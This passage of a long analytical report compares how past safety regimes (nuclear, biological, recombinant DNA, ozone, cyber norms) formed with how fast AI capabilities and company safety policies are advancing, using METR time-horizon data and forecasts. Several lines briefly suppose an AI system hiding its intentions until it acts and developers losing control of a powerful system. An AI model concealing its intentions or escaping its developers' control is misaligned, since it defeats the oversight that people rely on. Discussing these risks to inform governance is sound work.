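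From 2004 to 2009, offshore workers were more than four times as likely to die per hour worked in American waters as in European ones. Many of the same companies operated in both, so the difference can't have come only from the companies. The commission attributes it to differences in safety culture and regulation.

### Could AI developers build an INPO?

Only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models, fewer than the utilities in INPO, so their leaders could meet in one room as easily as the utilities' leaders did. But nobody can build a nuclear plant in secret or copy one over the internet. Ball points out that less careful AI developers can match earlier frontier models at a much lower cost.

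AI developers share only some of the consequences of one another's accidents. A disaster at one company could lead governments to restrict all of them, and this may be enough to make them cooperate after a frightening incident. But no law makes one developer pay for an accident at another. A developer that delays a model may also lose customers, a risk an electricity monopoly did not face. Governments could copy part of the nuclear system by requiring developers to insure each other up to a large sum. Like Buterin's liability rules, however, this would do little to prevent an irreversible catastrophe.

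The largest difference is that no American agency can keep an AI system switched off until it passes a safety inspection, as the NRC can with a nuclear reactor. The industry standards body that AI companies are planning would therefore have to rely on reputation, customers and insurers to deal with a company like Peach Bottom's owner, although INPO had most of those sources of pressure and still needed the NRC.

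Oil executives and regulators gave the commission reasons to doubt that the oil industry could copy INPO, and several apply to AI. Exxon's chief executive said that his industry kept moving to new places and introducing new technologies. The commission noted that nuclear operators used a small number of known designs at fixed sites. Oil companies also worried about revealing trade secrets to inspectors from rival firms and about breaking antitrust law by cooperating. AI developers could reduce the risk to trade secrets by using inspectors who work for none of them, but they would then lose some of the knowledge that INPO gains by borrowing staff from nuclear operators.

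### Counting bodies and wreckage

All these regimes could measure failure. In aviation, a risk of one death in 13.7 million boardings still means about 330 deaths a year if airlines carry about 4.5 billion passengers, as they did in 2019. That is enough for analysts to compare regions and decades. Investigators can also work out what happened in each crash from the wreckage and, usually, a flight recorder.

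The Navy's clean record is informative for a similar reason. At its loss rate before SUBSAFE, the Navy would have lost about sixteen submarines between 1963 and 2010. It lost the *Scorpion* in 1968, but that submarine had not completed SUBSAFE certification. Given that earlier rate, going decades without losing a certified submarine is strong evidence of improvement. Developers who have never lost control of a powerful AI system have no earlier rate to compare with, so their clean record could come from good safeguards, weak models or luck.

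The machines also changed little while people learned about them. The undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island began operating in 1974 and ran until 2019, so a lesson from the 1979 accident remained useful there for forty years. INPO can inspect each plant every two years because the plant changes little in that time. An AI developer may replace its leading model several times in two years, so inspectors who return with the same questions may find the old dangers matter less than new ones.

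Some AI harms, such as attacks on computer networks, fit the older pattern. These attacks happen often, leave records and usually allow defenders to recover, so security teams can count them and test whether a new rule reduces them. But an AI system that hides its intentions may leave no comparable record until it acts.

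## Regimes for dangers that allow few trials or none

Airlines learned from hundreds of crashes, but governments trying to prevent a nuclear war, or an epidemic from an engineered microbe, had no comparable record to learn from. They based most of their rules on theory, tests and a few frightening events, and AI developers may have to do the same.

### The plan to control the bomb

Physicists worried about a nuclear arms race before anyone had built a bomb. Niels Bohr raised the danger with Winston Churchill in May 1944 and with Franklin Roosevelt that August. After Hiroshima, the idea of handing the technology to an international body gained wide support. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call this a rare moment when influential people in the country with a monopoly seriously considered giving it up.

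On 14 June 1946 the American representative, Bernard Baruch, told a new United Nations commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams 2005). Under his plan, an international authority would control the dangerous stages of nuclear work in every country, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. Within days the Soviet Union proposed that countries ban and destroy the bombs first, because each government wanted the other to take the first risk.

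Zaidi and Dafoe consider the Baruch Plan's failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes would each have been enough. The American and Soviet governments had conflicting interests worldwide, mistrust had been growing since early 1945, and Washington had given up hope by mid-1946. According to an online essay, *you need to know about the baruch plan*, negotiations continued until 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb. Governments founded the much weaker International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1957.

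People noticed this danger early, understood it fairly well, and had a detailed plan less than a year after the first test. They then spent decades trying to agree on a rule, so better warnings would have helped very little.

### How a taboo on use developed

Governments failed to control the bomb, but a norm against using it slowly developed. Tannenwald (2005), in *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, defines the nuclear taboo as a de facto prohibition on using nuclear weapons first. She means the shared belief that such use is wrong, not just the fact that nobody has used one since 1945.

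In 1945 there was no such belief. About 86% of Americans surveyed shortly after the war approved of the atomic bombings. People could have come to regard the bomb as a bigger version of the bombs that had already burned Tokyo, or as something like poison gas, which armies had used in the First World War and mostly avoided in the Second. Tannenwald describes how the second view won:

1. President Truman stopped further atomic bombing the day after Nagasaki, and in 1946 he put the weapons under civilian control.
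2. In 1948 a UN commission grouped atomic weapons with chemical and biological ones as "weapons of mass destruction", separate from ordinary arms.
3. A protest movement grew in the 1950s. The Soviet Union encouraged parts of it to embarrass the United States, but it also had wide popular appeal.
4. Each crisis that ended without a nuclear strike became a precedent for the next.
5. From 1961, non-aligned countries used their numbers in the UN General Assembly to pass resolutions calling for a ban on use.

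The American government resisted for much of this time. In 1956 the country's most senior military officer predicted that the use of nuclear weapons "would become accepted throughout the world". By the Vietnam War, American officials thought even a small nuclear strike on a country without nuclear weapons would be a political disaster. In 1974 the United States gave up its plans to use nuclear explosions in industry, partly because industrial use would have made nuclear explosions seem normal.

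The nuclear taboo is probably the best historical evidence that a decentralized norm can restrain the use of a catastrophic technology. No treaty created it, and the most powerful country opposed it. But it began after bombs had destroyed two cities, and it wasn't well established until the 1960s. Tannenwald says the slow spread of nuclear weapons gave the taboo time to develop. AI capabilities spread between developers much faster. She also thinks chance mattered, because the taboo might have developed quite differently, or not at all, if Eisenhower had been president before Truman.

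Scott Sagan, who also studied nuclear near misses, prefers to call the non-use of nuclear weapons a "tradition" rather than a taboo, because he thinks leaders held back mainly out of prudence. Tannenwald replies that leaders spoke of a moral obligation and felt bound by it. Her account suggests that Richard Nixon and Henry Kissinger may not have shared the taboo but knew that other people's belief in it constrained them. If AI developers follow a safety norm only out of prudence, they may drop it when breaking it looks profitable. Outside disapproval could still restrain them if outsiders could see what they were doing.

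### Treaties after Cuba

In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and the two countries came close to war. Two agreements followed within a year. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct hotline, because messages between their leaders had taken hours to arrive during the crisis. In August, together with Britain, they signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water. They had been negotiating a test ban since 1958, so the crisis sped up an agreement that diplomats had already prepared. France and China didn't join, and the three original signatories moved their tests underground.

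The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) took longer. Ireland began pressing for an agreement in 1958, the General Assembly backed the idea in 1961, and the treaty opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted IAEA inspections. In return, they received access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would negotiate disarmament.

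In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine do. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is part of the reason, along with the security guarantees that the superpowers gave their allies and the difficulty of making a bomb. Inspectors missed a secret nuclear programme in Iraq until after the Gulf War of 1991. Governments agreed on stronger inspections in 1997, but countries can choose whether to accept them. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

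The nuclear nonproliferation treaty has gone sixteen years without an agreed review. AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026) reports that its 191 parties failed for the third time in a row in May 2026, after the United States and Iran clashed throughout the conference. Iran had not let inspectors into nuclear sites that the United States bombed in 2025. New START, the treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, had expired in February, and Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) reports that negotiators removed a direct call for the two countries to begin talks on a successor. In November, Khotcholava's *The fault lines that persist six months on* (2026) found that countries were still divided over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses.

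### Skill or luck

Early accounts of the Cuban missile crisis, many by Kennedy's associates, credited brilliant management for an American victory. Morgan (2023), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, traces how historians came to see the outcome as a dangerous draw that the two sides reached through miscalculation, last-minute compromise and good luck.

The peaceful outcome can't settle this disagreement. Suppose one historian thinks skilful leaders kept the risk of nuclear war in 1962 to 1%, while another puts it at one in three, the lower end of the range Kennedy reportedly gave. Peace was 99% likely on the first view and 67% likely on the second, so the peaceful outcome favours the first view by only about 1.5 to 1. The world would have to survive eight such crises before the evidence favoured the first view by 20 to 1.

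People's actions during the crisis, including the near misses described earlier, are more informative than its outcome. Bennett points out that many records are still classified, so the known close calls give only a lower limit on the danger. But Engelsberg Ideas' *The use and abuse of the Cuban Missile Crisis* argues that both countries now have much better procedures for preventing a catastrophe than in 1962. If so, they learned from a crisis they survived partly by luck.

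Tannenwald (1999), in *The Nuclear Taboo*, accepts that luck played a part but thinks a norm is also needed to explain why nobody has used nuclear weapons since 1945. Her case is strongest where the United States had little fear of nuclear retaliation, as in Vietnam. Luck probably mattered more with false alarms, because an officer who believes enemy missiles are coming thinks the other side has already broken the taboo. An AI norm could likewise discourage deliberate misuse without preventing accidents.

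### A biological ban without inspectors

Governments banned germ warfare as early as 1925, when the Geneva Protocol prohibited the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons. Countries could still make the weapons, and many reserved the right to use them in retaliation. Japan signed the protocol without ratifying it, and its army spread plague and other diseases in China during the Second World War. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which took effect in 1975, also banned development, production and stockpiles, but it has no inspectors. A country that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

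The Soviet Union, one of the treaty's three depositary governments, secretly enlarged its own weapons programme. In 1973 it set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian laboratories, and the programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. A senior Soviet scientist defected in 1989 and described the programme to the British, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992. Only then could outside researchers map the cases and find that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

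The 1979 anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk was the kind of survivable warning that people hope for from AI, but it took thirteen years to establish what had happened because the Soviet government, which was responsible, controlled the evidence. By then more than a hundred countries had joined the Biological Weapons Convention, so anyone who measured the norm by counting signatures would have thought it was strong. Counting the companies that have signed an AI safety pledge could be just as misleading.

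The later ban on chemical weapons, which took effect in 1997, does have inspectors. By 2023 they had verified the destruction of every stockpile that members had declared. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), a comparison of security agreements, concludes that inspections played crucial roles in this ban and in the American–Russian START treaties, and that AI agreements will need strong verification too. But inspectors can't guarantee compliance. Syria joined the treaty in 2013, and international investigators later found that its forces had continued to use chemical weapons.

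### Two years for recombinant DNA

In February 1975, a month before the Biological Weapons Convention took effect, scientists met at Asilomar in California to agree on rules for recombinant DNA research, which joins genes from different species. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, compare the two events and note that individual scientists organised the meeting, while states negotiated the treaty.

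The worry began with Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist who planned to put DNA from a monkey tumour virus into a kind of bacteria that lives in the human gut. At a summer school in Sicily in 1971, about eighty scientists argued about the hazards until midnight, according to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*. Many of the people doing such work were biochemists, who had less experience with dangerous organisms than microbiologists had, according to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*. *A Controversy On Tape* reports that participants at a 1973 conference decided to make their concerns public.

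In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* and *Nature* asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. According to *Trust in Science*, one kind would create self-copying DNA carrying genes for antibiotic resistance or bacterial toxins, and the other would combine self-copying DNA with DNA from animal viruses. At Asilomar, scientists replaced most of this pause with the principles that every experiment should include containment and that its strictness should match the estimated risk. Riskier experiments would need sealed laboratories, or weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of American biology, issued guidelines based on these principles.

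Two years were enough for several reasons. The leading researchers knew each other and could identify the experiments that worried them. The letter asked for a delay, which was a small sacrifice for most laboratories. NIH could cut off a scientist's money without waiting for a new law. Few companies had a stake yet, since Genentech, the first big genetic engineering company, started only in April 1976. Some scientists still objected to the precautions. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* quotes Francis Black of Yale, who thought that "it behooves us to accept some risk" and warned at an earlier meeting that precautions would reduce the number of grants and delay progress against cancer.

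NIH soon had to deal with breaches. In 1977 researchers in San Francisco racing to copy the insulin gene used a piece of DNA that NIH had not yet approved. They said they destroyed the results and started again. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried gene therapy on two patients abroad without his university's permission, and lost some of his NIH grants.

The feared epidemics never came, and NIH began to relax its rules in the late 1970s as experiments suggested that the danger was smaller than people had thought. Asilomar is good evidence that scientists can agree on precautions before anyone has been hurt, but much weaker evidence that those precautions would have contained a severe danger, because a few breaches turned out to be harmless.

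### One scientist and the edited babies

Forty years later, scientists tried the same method on heritable genome editing, which changes an embryo's DNA in a way that its descendants can inherit. A tool called CRISPR had made such editing much cheaper. *Trust in Science* notes that, as before, informal talks led to a published call for a ban on certain uses, and then to a conference. The organisers of a summit in Washington in December 2015 declared that it would be irresponsible to create a pregnancy with an edited embryo until researchers had solved the safety problems and society broadly agreed. Some countries already banned such pregnancies by law.

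In November 2018, He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. A third child was born later. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

Several American scientists had known about He Jiankui's plans, and some had urged him to stop, but none raised a public alarm. Scientists were in a position to notice a breach of the norm, but nobody had the job of receiving their warnings. He Jiankui also didn't need a grant from the people who objected, so they lacked the power that NIH had over Berg's colleagues. The norm recovered because the breach did not harm anyone outside the experiment. Chinese lawmakers later made this kind of editing a specific crime, and nobody has announced another birth from an edited embryo.

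### Ozone and a treaty built for revision

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases common in spray cans and refrigerators, would rise into the stratosphere and destroy ozone, which protects life from ultraviolet light. Nobody had yet measured any ozone loss. The first responses were decentralized. American consumers bought fewer sprays, the manufacturer S. C. Johnson stopped using CFCs in 1975, and the state of Oregon banned them in spray cans. The US government banned most CFC sprays from 1978, and Canada, Norway and Sweden also acted. These measures reduced CFC use for a while, but uses other than sprays kept growing.

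In March 1985 states signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research and cooperation but not to any cuts. Two months later British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s.

The protocol also has a process for learning. Expert panels review the science and the available substitutes at least every four years. Members can then vote to tighten the limits on chemicals the protocol already covers, and the decision binds all of them without ratification by each parliament. In 1990 they decided to end the use of CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date for industrial countries to 1996.

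The search for substitutes was largely decentralized. Engineers from rival companies sat on the protocol's technical committees and compared ways to clean circuit boards or cool food without CFCs, which is why Charles Sabel and David Victor treat the protocol as a model of experimentalist governance. But binding law created the demand for substitutes. Members could not trade CFCs with countries that stayed out, and a fund helped poorer members pay for the change. Voluntary action began within about a year of the warning, but bringing global use under control took thirteen years and a treaty.

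In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell sharply. They could detect the violation by sampling the air, without needing permission to enter any factory. Nobody has a comparable way to detect a dangerous AI model from a distance. Ozone loss also developed over decades, slowly enough for the world to survive thirteen years of argument. Even so, the ozone layer over Antarctica may not recover until about 2066.

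### Rules for state hackers

Russia first raised the issue of computer attacks between states at the UN General Assembly in 1998. A group of government experts failed to agree in 2005. In 2015 a later group, with members from the United States, Russia and China, settled on eleven voluntary norms. Under these norms, for example, states should not damage each other's critical infrastructure in peacetime or attack the teams that respond to computer emergencies. The General Assembly endorsed them that December.

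The same month, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. The 2017 NotPetya attack, which the United States and Britain also attributed to Russia, did an estimated $10 billion of damage worldwide. In 2024 American agencies said that Chinese state hackers had hidden in some critical networks for at least five years, ready to disrupt them in a crisis. China denied it. Poland blamed Russia for attacks on its wind and solar farms and a large heating plant in December 2025.

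States still discuss the norms, and in 2025 they agreed to set up a permanent UN forum to do so. But seventeen years of talks produced rules that the strongest states appear to break when it suits them, and frequent, survivable failures have not led them to stop. Software researchers did better with their disclosure deadlines because they could punish a slow company by publishing the flaw. A state that identifies its attacker has no comparably easy response, and it may want to keep the same methods for its own use.

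### Why some rules came faster

| Danger | When experts recognised it | First norm | Binding rule | Early test of compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use of nuclear weapons | 1944–1945 | Tentative taboo, 1950s | No general ban that the nuclear powers accept | Held in the crises of the 1950s and 1962 |
| Spread of nuclear weapons | 1944–1945 | UN resolution, 1961 | NPT, in force 1970 | Inspectors missed Iraq's programme until 1991 |
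| Biological weapons | First World War | Ban on use, 1925 | Ban on possession, in force 1975 | Soviet Union broke it from the start and admitted this in 1992 |
| Recombinant DNA | 1971 | Berg letter, 1974 | NIH guidelines, 1976, for research it funded | Small breaches in 1977 and 1980, with corrections or penalties |
| Heritable genome editing | By 2015, as CRISPR spread | Summit statement, 2015 | National laws, which differ | One scientist broke it in 2018 |
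| Ozone loss | 1974 | Limits on spray cans, 1975–1978 | Montreal Protocol, in force 1989 | Scientists exposed a large breach in 2018, and emissions fell |
| State cyberattacks | 1998 | UN norms, 2015 | None specific to these norms | Hackers attacked Ukraine's power grid in 2015 |

Scientists acted fastest when the rule required little sacrifice and named a few specific actions. But genome editing also quickly got a simple rule, and it failed its first serious test. NIH's guidelines and the Montreal Protocol lasted better because those who ignored them could lose grants in the first case and trade in the second.

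Regimes developed more slowly for technologies with military value. Governments wanted nuclear, biological and cyber weapons for themselves and feared that rivals would cheat, whereas spray cans were of little use to armies. Timing also mattered. Biologists agreed on their rules just before large amounts of private money arrived, and might have found it much harder to agree five years later.

Frontier AI has some of the features that helped at Asilomar, since only a few companies lead the field and their researchers know each other. But investors have been funding AI for years, and armed forces already want the technology. A developer can also hide a dangerous experiment much more easily than a factory can hide its CFC emissions. The recombinant DNA timetable is therefore a poor forecast for AI unless governments or customers acquire something like NIH's power to withhold funding.

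### Lessons that researchers draw for AI

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to think about AI, some of which offer lessons about timing. Toby Ord notes that Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project despite extraordinary security. He concludes that AI developers can't count on a long lead over their rivals, so they should not leave safety work until just before they build a very powerful system. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the NPT became possible only once the superpowers could destroy each other and saw a shared interest in stopping others from getting the bomb. They doubt that the leading AI powers will reach a similar agreement until those powers share an idea of what a stable situation would look like.

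Others look for something inspectors could count. Mauricio Baker thinks checking compliance with an AI treaty could be about as manageable as it was for nuclear treaties, if governments concentrate on advanced chips and develop the methods early. Girish Sastry and colleagues also compare chips to uranium, but admit that chips are harder to detect because they aren't radioactive. Another limit is that if someone releases a trained model's weights, others can use it without the hardware its developer needed to train it.

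Critics of the nuclear comparison object that AI is a general-purpose technology, that private companies lead its development, and that experts disagree about its risks. Many also criticise proposals for an "IAEA for AI" because inspectors would have to track software that changes quickly and is easy to move. Hatz answers that a comparison can be useful even when the two cases differ, since we learn something by finding out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI. That is a reasonable defence of studying nuclear history, but it gives no reason to expect AI rules to develop as fast as nuclear rules did.

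Zaidi and Dafoe point to a difference that could make AI harder to control than nuclear weapons. Once a country can reliably retaliate after a nuclear attack, more weapons add little, so rivals can stop building them. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop being useful. They also note that the world saw what the bomb did to two cities before it tried to control the technology, but may not see such a demonstration of future technologies.

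The most useful historical comparison for AI might also change faster than researchers can study it. Hatz observes that early papers compared AI to the physics of the 1940s, while recent ones more often look to the later treaties and inspections.

### The cases that history leaves out

Only societies that survive can write histories of how they survived, so Pelopidas (2020), in *Power, luck, and scholarly responsibility at the end of the world(s)*, argues that research on nuclear weapons suffers from a "survivability bias". The dispute over the anthropic shadow concerns how much to adjust for this bias. Even those who would make no adjustment have only one Cold War to study. Zaidi and Dafoe make the same point about the Baruch Plan, where one large shock could have changed the result. They recommend studying how people made their decisions and putting less weight on the outcome.

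The choice of cases also affects the answer. The time from expert warning to binding rule was five years for recombinant DNA and fifteen for ozone, an average of ten. It was twenty-five years for the spread of nuclear weapons and fifty for biological weapons (counting from 1925), an average of about thirty-eight. One could therefore support either an optimistic or a pessimistic answer by choosing two of these cases. Hatz's review also has a selection problem because it left out works that made no recommendation about AI, so it may well have excluded works that concluded nuclear history offers AI no useful guidance.

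Seven cases are too few to give a precise success rate, even if they had been chosen at random. Four of the seven in the table can fairly count as successes (the two nuclear norms, recombinant DNA and ozone). In a random sample, that result would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 18% to 90%, at 95% confidence. The cases aren't random, because scholars mostly write about dangers that became famous. Some dangers may have disappeared after a conversation between two engineers that neither wrote down, and those successes are missing from the record too.

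## AI capabilities and company safety rules from 2023 to mid-2026

Nuclear treaties and ozone rules show only how quickly people responded to other dangers. Researchers have measured how fast AI systems improve, and the dates on company documents show how fast one safety rule spread between developers, so the two speeds can be compared.

### Measuring progress in human working time

METR, a non-profit research group that tests AI systems, measures progress by what it calls the time horizon. As *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines it, a model's 50% time horizon is how long people usually need for the tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

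1. METR pays professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has to rely on estimates.
2. An AI agent attempts each task six times.
3. Researchers fit a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time, and find the length of task at which the chance is 50%.

The curve can be written as

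P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where t is the human time, h is the 50% time horizon and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose h is four hours and b is 1. The agent then has an 80% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 20% chance of completing a sixteen-hour one, but it reaches 99% only on tasks that take people less than about two and a half minutes. The horizon measures difficulty, so an agent with a four-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work for four hours. On tasks they can do, agents usually finish several times faster than people.

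METR first estimated in March 2025 that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) repeated the work in January 2026 with a larger set of 228 tasks. The doubling time since 2019 was similar, at about 196 days, but it was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. The horizon rose from about three and a half minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. METR corrected a statistical mistake in March 2026, so these values are approximate.

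The 89-day figure depends heavily on the choice of tasks. Before changing some of them, METR put the doubling time since 2024 at 109 days. Over eighteen months, a 109-day doubling time means 33-fold growth, compared with 71-fold at 89 days.

A doubling time of about four months is probably a safer working figure. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) suggested that the doubling time might have fallen to four months in 2024. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), citing The Information, gives METR's November 2026 estimate as 3.6 months.

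### When the models outgrew the test

By early 2026 the best models were succeeding at nearly all the tasks in METR's set. Researchers can estimate a model's time horizon accurately only if it fails a good number of tasks, and just 31 of the 228 tasks took people eight hours or more. METR had timed people on five of those 31 and estimated the rest. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 66 hours). In May, just over three months after releasing the larger set, METR added a warning that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable.

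In January, Cotra, who works at METR, guessed that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026, and gave a 20% chance that it would exceed 40 hours. By early March she thought her forecasts were much too conservative.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, presents METR's results on a new set of tasks. Faisal reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week. But the models did less well on work that requires judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of them useful. Sayash Kapoor, co-author of *AI as Normal Technology*, said this did not surprise him.

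The Epoch Capabilities Index is a steadier measure because it doesn't depend on one set of tasks. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, which can still distinguish between models that have reached the top of one test. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best score had grown by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* mentions a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. By that rule, 14 points a year would mean a doubling about every 4.3 months. This suggests that the trend continued after METR's tasks became too easy, but it doesn't independently confirm METR's figure, because the rule of thumb comes from models that METR tested.

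Progress may have sped up again inside Anthropic. Four METR researchers spent eleven weeks at the company and estimated that its internal capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), reports that the rate rose from roughly 15 to 29 points a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 times for the speed-up. If the same rule of thumb applied to Anthropic's index, 29 points a year would mean a doubling about every two months.

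METR guessed that help from AI accounted for about 80% of the extra speed by October 2026. If so, help from AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times as fast as before (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). This would be an early form of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors with less and less human involvement.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its researchers found most informative. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think faster growth in spending and other inputs could explain much of the acceleration. The acceleration is plausible, but its size and cause are still uncertain.

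### What changes while a rule spreads

If the time horizon doubles every d months, it grows during a learning cycle of L months by a factor of

2^(L/d)

| Doubling time | Growth in 6 months | Growth in 18 months | Growth in 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.8 times | 6 times | 11 times |
| 4 months | 2.8 times | 23 times | 64 times |
| 3.6 months | 3.2 times | 32 times | 102 times |
| 89 days | 4.1 times | 71 times | 295 times |

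The idea of a frontier safety policy took about eighteen months to spread through most of the industry. If a rule written for agents doing one-hour tasks spread at the same pace, and the length of tasks agents can do doubled every four months, agents would be doing 23-hour tasks, or about three working days, by the time the last company adopted the rule. Biologists took two years to get from the Berg letter to the first NIH guidelines, and at that pace the tasks would be 64 times as long.

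A ban on giving an agent the password to a power grid works as well after that much growth as before, but requiring a person to read every action an agent takes becomes impractical when the agent works through three days of tasks in an afternoon. Frontier safety policies are meant to last because they tie safeguards to what a model can do, whatever its name or size. But developers need tests that can still measure those capabilities as models improve, and METR's experience shows how quickly a good test can stop being able to do so.

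### Longer tasks and greater danger

A time horizon does not measure danger, because one model might help someone make a pathogen by answering a single question in a minute, while another could do a month of bookkeeping harmlessly. How much harm a model can do also depends on who can use it, what it is connected to, and how well people have prepared defences.

METR's tasks are also tidier than most real work, with clear goals that a computer can score. METR expects horizons for different kinds of valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) add that nobody knows what horizon an AI would need before a company would rather lose its programmers than stop using AI for coding, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

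Naam argues that the benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in practice. OpenAI and Google have both published figures on how often AI completes their own research tasks. He uses these figures to estimate an 80% time horizon of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for unclear or impossible tasks. Estimates based on the benchmarks are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

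The rate of progress in OpenAI's figures depends on the success rate one chooses. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* reports that between March and October 2026, the share of tasks that agents completed without help rose from 23% to 46% for two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% for four-to-eight-hour tasks. Fitting METR's curve to these numbers, with each task at the middle of its range, gives a 50% time horizon that grows from about 51 minutes to 133, doubling roughly every five months. The 80% time horizon grows only from about 13 minutes to 16. Two points are very few for fitting a curve, and the 80% values lie well outside the data. Still, the figures are consistent with agents getting much better at long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones.

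A company that wants to replace an employee with AI needs it to work reliably, which supports Naam's doubts about forecasts of rapid automation. A criminal may not need that reliability, because an agent with a 20% chance of breaking into a computer network has about an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. The faster of the two trends may therefore be the one that matters for misuse.

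### How many learning cycles remain

Forecasters disagree widely about how long norms have to develop. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, gave a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would exist before 2029. He means, roughly, that a company would choose AI researchers alone over the best human researchers without AI. Three months later, after METR's report on Anthropic, all the forecasters in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), including Kokotajlo, predicted that such an AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

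Their forecast rests heavily on one report with much of its evidence removed. In every version of their earlier model, the chance of such a large acceleration by November was at most 4%, so the model was clearly missing something, and they could not say with confidence what. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that even most people who fear an AI takeover think it is more likely to be a few years away than a few months.

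The Forecasting Research Institute found much longer timelines. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), its median expert expected artificial general intelligence in 2050 and its median superforecaster (someone with a strong forecasting record) in 2047, assuming it arrives before 2100. The institute set a demanding standard, requiring AI to outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

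Counting from November 2026, the two views leave time for very different numbers of complete learning cycles:

| Length of one cycle | Cycles before the end of 2027 | Cycles before the middle of 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2 | 47 |
| 18 months | 0 | 15 |
| 9 years, as for INPO | 0 | 2 |
| 21 years, as for ocean liners | 0 | 1 |

If the fast view is right, people will have to rely mostly on rules they already have or can agree on within months. If the slow view is right, companies that learn in eighteen months will have plenty of time, but governments that learn as slowly as those that made the rules for ocean liners will not. A model could become dangerous in biology or hacking long before AI outperforms lawyers and accountants, so safety rules may be needed before either date, and the slow view probably allows fewer useful cycles than the table suggests.

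### The spread of the frontier safety policy

In September 2023, Anthropic published the first frontier safety policy, a set of rules that link a model's measured capabilities to the safeguards it requires. Its Responsible Scaling Policy defined AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous organisms. If tests showed that a model had reached a higher level, the company would have to add that level's safeguards before going further.

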